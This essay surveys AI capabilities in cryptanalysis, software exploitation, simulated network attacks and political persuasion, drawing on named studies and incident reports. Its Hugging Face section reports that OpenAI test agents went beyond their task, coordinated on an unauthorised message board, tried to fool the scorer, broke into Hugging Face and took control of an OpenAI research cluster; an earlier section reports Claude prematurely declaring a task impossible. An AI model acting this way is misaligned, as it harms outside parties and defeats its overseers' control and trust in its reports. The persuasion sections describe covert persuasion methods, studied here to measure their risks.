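HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they become powerful enough. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a standard, and the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

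Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk.

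Claude worked with one researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The researcher mostly gave advice about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several agents worked at once and sent each other messages. Two of them investigated the idea that became the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they discussed it until they agreed. Having two agents may have been important, because a model that has written that an idea is hopeless tends to keep treating it as hopeless.

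In a second project, Claude needed people to keep it going. It was trying to break a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After a researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, Claude rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, which told Claude to aim for a hard, publishable result and not to switch to another cipher. Claude eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

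The AES work produced about a billion tokens of output, a thousand times the capacity of a one-million-token context window, so later agents had to rely on reports written by earlier ones. Two researchers needed nearly a month of checking to become confident in the result. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

### Lattice cryptography

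HAWK's security depended on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's existing standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, also depend on lattices. In November 2026, Anthropic published new results about them that it had found using unreleased Claude models, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

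The main result is an algorithm for a quantum computer that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. Suppose n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, raising n from 256 to 512 makes it 2²⁵⁶ times longer. A simple example of a quasi-polynomial attack would take

n^(log₂ n)

steps. The same increase in n would then raise the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, or only about 131,000 times. A larger lattice would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

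Such formulas describe how the amount of computation grows, but they leave out constants that can make an attack useless in practice. Anthropic shared its findings with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, two weeks before publishing them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks are impractical too, but they need vastly less computation. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more parts, so the improvement in the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

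CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it doesn't know whether this will make real systems easier to break. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards and choose the highest security level they can. Anthropic reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure.

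Claude beat the reviewers of HAWK but has not broken the standards. The two results are weak evidence of how often such searches succeed, because companies have less reason to publish failures. CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt.

### Mistakes in software

Attackers more often exploit mistakes in software than weaknesses in mathematics. Cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) reported in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about. The flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and some had gone unnoticed for a long time, including in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also turn known flaws into working attacks quickly and cheaply.

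This kind of search suits a stateless model because a program can give each run a different piece of code to examine, and no run needs the others' results. The model can test a suspected flaw on a private copy of the software.

By July, Anthropic was describing a backlog like the one in laboratories, with models finding flaws faster than people could confirm and repair them. The total of several thousand flaws doesn't show how many would let an attacker into a well-run network, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. But experts had been examining some of this code for years, so the models have clearly outdone them at finding mistakes.

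### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the second job on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it without help. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts,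 which no model had done before. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates these results to May 2026.

If every step were equally hard, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts would correspond to a 3.7% chance of failure per step, and completing them in six of ten would correspond to 1.6%. But each version had only ten attempts, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

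The longer trend is clearer. AISI had estimated that AI's abilities in this area were doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as Tokenfeed also reported. At the first rate, these abilities would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, 5.9-fold.

These tests are easier than a real attack in some ways. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that AISI gave the model explicit instructions and access to the network. A range with a fixed series of steps also mainly measures how far an attacker can get, and tells us less about how it would cope if staff responded during the attack, for example by changing passwords. But the model did better with more computing power, so the scores may underestimate what a better-funded attacker could achieve.

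A good experiment on tools and agents would have one model attack the same network twice, once running its own commands and once with a person asking it what to do and typing in each command. No such comparison appears to have been published. The AES project comes closest, because the same model went from giving up to finding a new attack after its scaffold changed. But its instructions also changed, and it worked as an agent both times.

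### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state had sponsored had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, often sending several requests a second, faster than anyone could type commands.

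People chose the targets and built the scaffold. They also stepped in at about four to six points in each attack, for example to decide whether to go from exploring a network to breaking into it, and what data to take. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence to assess its account of the attacks.

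If the account is accurate, Claude did most of the work towards a goal that people set. The people mattered more than their share of the work suggests, because a wrong choice at one of those few points could have wasted everything Claude did afterwards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no one had chosen it as a target. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and return a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test.

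*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

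#### How they organised

An agent with an impossible task started the board by asking for help. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task but a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others, many of which divided their assignments further. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

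The agents also developed rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some set up mailboxes, and some later signed their messages. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, another announced a countdown and waited for objections. It then took over the file, and the first agent thanked it after returning.

The rules often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, and others overwrote work that somebody had asked them to leave alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

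#### What they were after

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. In most of their joint work, they tried to understand or fool this scorer, and they hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

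| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI agents they used for much of the analysis were often unreliable. They are more confident that the scorer mattered more to the agents than stolen answers did.

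The agents didn't need to do any of this, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

#### Coherence without a lasting memory

No single network call contained a plan for the week, and no agent carried the work from beginning to end. The message board served as the group's memory, as the transcript does for one agent. An agent lost its recent memory when a technical fault reset it to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, where it and others could read them. An agent whose budget was running out could pass its work to another. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes".

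Some agents ended their own runs to collect information that only the others could use. For example, an agent could arrange for details about the scorer to reach the board, then submit its answer and stop before they arrived. Others pressured reluctant agents to do this, arguing that their own chances were already gone. A lone agent couldn't have run this experiment, because it would have stopped before the result arrived.

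Shared text only partly explained the agents' cooperation. An earlier group of agents had caused an outage, and on 5 July OpenAI began repairs that wiped that group's message board. Experiments restarted on the evening of 7 July, and new agents were communicating again within a day. They couldn't have read the old messages, so the tendency to cooperate must have been in the network's weights. OpenAI thinks it came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Having the same weights may also have made communication easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood very short messages that seemed to lack necessary context, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them.

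This is strong evidence that stateless calls can sustain a large project if they can read and write a common record, but weaker evidence that the project was well directed. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the week the investigators studied, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some agents drifted away from their original tasks altogether.

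Christiano's point is that a user can change what a language model "wants" by changing the prompt. In the break-in, the agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but nearly all of those continued anyway. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating. This fits Christiano's other prediction, about systems that come to want the reward itself.

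#### The defenders' response

The agents had advantages that an outside attacker would lack. They started inside OpenAI's network, in very large numbers, and some had enough computing budget to run for days. They still had to get into another company's systems, and they reached several of its server clusters within about two days.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. One agent took the refusals for an overloaded server and decided to wait until it recovered. This suggests that the agents adapted poorly to a human response, but it was hardly a fair test. Most of the group, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

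Agents that were still running turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, a security alert led staff to investigate, and the same day the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Cotra points out that the agents had made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the automatic scorer.

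## Could a language model persuade a population?

A claim that a language model is persuasive may mean that it can write one persuasive message, win over one person in a conversation, or shift the opinion of a whole population, which takes a campaign.

A stateless model can do the two smaller tasks because everything it needs, including the person's objections, fits into one context window. In recent experiments with leading models, a typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges, and the AI wrote about 294 words per exchange. That makes roughly 1,800 words, or 2,400 tokens, which would slightly exceed GPT-3's window but fills only about 0.25% of a one-million-token window.

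A campaign also needs an audience, a source that people trust, and months of adapting to rivals and the news. Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would have much advantage in this kind of long-term work.

### Messages and conversations

Early experiments mostly tested single messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues showed 4,829 people messages that GPT-3 and similar models wrote about policies such as a carbon tax. The messages changed opinions slightly, about as much as messages by ordinary people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a later experiment in which one message moved opinions by about six percentage points. In another experiment, GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of professional political consultants.

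Researchers then let people argue with the model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports similar conversations with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Those with the strongest beliefs changed their minds the most.

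Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. The 95% interval was wide, from 26% to 161%. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) quotes the 81.2% as the benefit of having personal details, but the comparison was with human debaters, so it doesn't measure that benefit.

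### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A much larger set of experiments tested the possible causes separately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average version of the chatbot moved their ratings by 9.4 points, and the table gives the effect of changing one thing about the chatbot.

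| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer training by the developer for a model of the same size (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| A second network choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

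Personal information made little difference, although many people have feared that AI would tailor propaganda to each voter.

The second network had learned from measured changes in people's opinions in 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and a program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the "GPT-N" procedure of generating, rating and selecting, applied to a single chat, but with ratings based on data about people and not just the model's own guesses. With the second network's help, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

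The changes that increased persuasion usually increased the number of factual claims, and often made those claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of methods, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate. However, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds.

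### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled people, including elite debaters and canvassers, over 18,978 conversations. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best of them could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

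| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

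The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It replied in less than a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The experimenters had also turned off copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared answers as a real campaign's staff might. Speed and a large store of facts are strengths of a question-answering system, and neither requires a goal that lasts beyond the conversation.

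The AI also got people to act. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI increased the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But the AI's effects on opinions did not predict its effects on behaviour, so a chatbot that changes minds about an issue won't necessarily get people to do anything about it.

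### Real elections

Voters in a presidential election have usually heard the main arguments many times. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could still persuade them. About 2,300 people in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland each talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates.

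In the US experiment, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. These effects are larger than those political adverts usually have, but Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

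The two American chatbots in the experiment moved people in opposite directions, so if both candidates had used them equally, much of the effect would probably have cancelled out. None of these experiments let a rival reply to the same voter the next day.

### How long the effects last

Several teams asked people the same questions again later. The table includes two experiments described below, by Chen and colleagues and by Velez and colleagues.

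| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 38% |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | More than a month | About a third |
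| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the time the experimenters offered people another bonus, about four and a half months later.

The conspiracy experiment is the exception. Perhaps people have less reason to return to a specific claim once they have seen it refuted, whereas they hear new arguments about taxes or immigration every week. A campaign on an ordinary political issue would still have to renew most of its effect every few months.

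### Getting people to talk

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who will do so without pay. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both how persuasive chatbots were and how hard it was to get people to talk to them in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

In two experiments with 10,417 people, the researchers' chatbot was about as persuasive as videos and adverts made by people. In the first, it increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points, but the increase had shrunk to 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then advertised a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people the advert reached, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the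 chatbot.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what such a campaign could do:

change in the population = effect of one conversation × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts.

| People who have a conversation | Calculation | Change in support after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 13 × 100% × 38% | 5 points |
| One adult in five | 13 × 20% × 38% | 1 point |
| As many as answered the advert | 13 × 0.9% × 38% | 0.04 points |

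The change in the last row is about 57,000 people out of 130 million American adults. That many people could decide a very close election if they lived in the right places, but the change would be too small for any opinion poll to detect. If only 14% of the effect lasted, as in the ten-month follow-up, the change in the middle row would fall from 1 point to less than 0.4.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48–74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison is very favourable to chatbots because it assumes that they keep all of their experimental effect in real life, while adverts keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per person persuaded.

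Text messages may be an easier way to reach people, since American campaigns already send billions of them each election cycle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns in the 2026 midterms were experimenting with AI that texts voters, mainly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a company could persuade people who already use its chatbot, whom it wouldn't need to recruit through advertising. They built a chatbot service that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to raise the subject only when it fitted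 naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imaginary referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret method would have moved about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

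The chatbot had few chances to persuade users, which was part of the problem. By the fifth week, only a third of the users with the biased chatbot had heard it mention basic income. The researchers then added both an economic news story and suggested questions about money to the service, but 40% still never heard the chatbot mention basic income.

If this were the whole explanation, the users who did hear the arguments should have changed their minds as much as those in the open conversation. The secret instructions raised the share of users who heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those users was about

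0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing comment seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical secret conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

The biased chatbot could have argued harder, but even so, its users were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that losing users' trust can also make a chatbot less persuasive.

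Persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would usually be, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the network to persuade, which worked well in the 2025 experiments.

### Influence operations

Governments and political groups already use language models in secret campaigns. The main public evidence comes from AI companies, which investigate misuse of their own services. They often rate a campaign from one to six on the Breakout Scale, based on how far it spreads beyond the accounts that started it and what response it provokes.

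Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the first three operations in the table. The data centre campaign is from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), and its rating is from SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. The last row is from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

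| Operation | Main use of the model | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation service aimed at Malaysia | Building and running about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Category 2, with no sign that it reached real communities |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Writing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category 3, with no evidence of an audience beyond a set of video channels |
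| Russian state media | Writing and translating articles and captions | From about 2,000 views for one post to text read on air |
| China-linked campaign against US data centres | Writing social media posts | Category 1 |
| Russian "think tank" in Latin America | Writing internal reports | Category 5 |

One person ran the Bangladesh operation using a program that called Claude repeatedly. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions, and another program scheduled the finished videos. The setup was largely a scaffold with a propaganda goal, and it could run for long periods with little supervision. Every batch followed the same format, so the system doesn't seem to have adjusted to its audience's response.

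The Russian think tank spread furthest and relied least on AI for its public material. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what it published was original work by employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The state media also reached people through existing channels. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns at OpenAI, said of earlier operations that AI could produce more content but did not solve the main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way, LAist reported.

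These reports can't cover campaigns the reporting company can't see, such as those that run on another company's model or on an open model on the campaign's own computers. The most careful operators may choose these models for that reason. The Breakout Scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not how many people changed their minds. A dashboard in the Malaysian operation recorded millions of views for one politician, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and the service existed partly to generate artificial views.

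Karthik Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. His argument reasonably challenges claims that AI could swing a country, but it is weak evidence against smaller effects, because nobody could separate a change of a tenth of a point from the effects of everything else that happens in an election.

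### Influence without a plan

Suppose a billion people use the same chatbot and it leans slightly towards one side of a political question. The leaning came from the training text or from the people who rated its answers, and nobody chose it. Each conversation is separate, and none is part of a campaign. The chatbot could still shift opinion because every conversation uses the same weights and so leans the same way.

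Human advisers have biases too, but these partly cancel out. Imagine 10,000 people who each ask a different friend about an issue, and suppose the friends' advice typically moves people 5 points one way or the other at random. The average shift will usually be around

5 / √10,000 = 0.05 points.

If all 10,000 people ask a chatbot that moves each of them 1 point in the same direction, the average shift is 1 point, which is 20 times the friends' average. In a larger population, the friends' average would be even smaller, but the chatbot's would stay the same.

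Some evidence suggests that models favor one side of an issue and that this can affect people's opinions. Potter and colleagues (2024) found that 18 models all favored Biden over Trump in a simulated vote. They then had 935 registered voters discuss the candidates with a model that had no instructions to persuade. About a fifth of the Trump supporters became less supportive of him. In a side test in the basic income study, 2,922 people discussed social media with either a balanced chatbot or one instructed to be positive about it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. But participants in both studies were paid to discuss a set topic, and the chatbot's bias in the second study was deliberate.

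People also ask chatbots about politics on their own. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. A mistake about a deadline could keep someone from voting without changing their opinion.

But such conversations are a small part of what people use chatbots for. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude a few weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At those rates, a billion people having ten conversations a week would still have about 50 million conversations about elections or voting, and ask for a recommendation in one million. However, people who raise politics are probably more interested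 in it than average, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

It is also unclear whether small effects add up. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the influence was growing. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as users with few openings, but were no more persuaded. However, people may use a chatbot for years, and most users in the experiment heard only a few arguments, so it can't rule out a slow cumulative effect.

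Other influences may weaken a shared leaning. People can switch between chatbots that lean in different ways, and chatbots often agree with their users, which would push people further towards views they already favoured. A consistent leaning is also fairly easy to detect, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same political questions many times and publish the answers.

A chatbot's leaning could therefore change public opinion a little without any goal-directed system behind it. But the leaning would not adapt if people began to resist. Someone would have to measure the results and change the chatbot's training or instructions, which the company that runs it could do.
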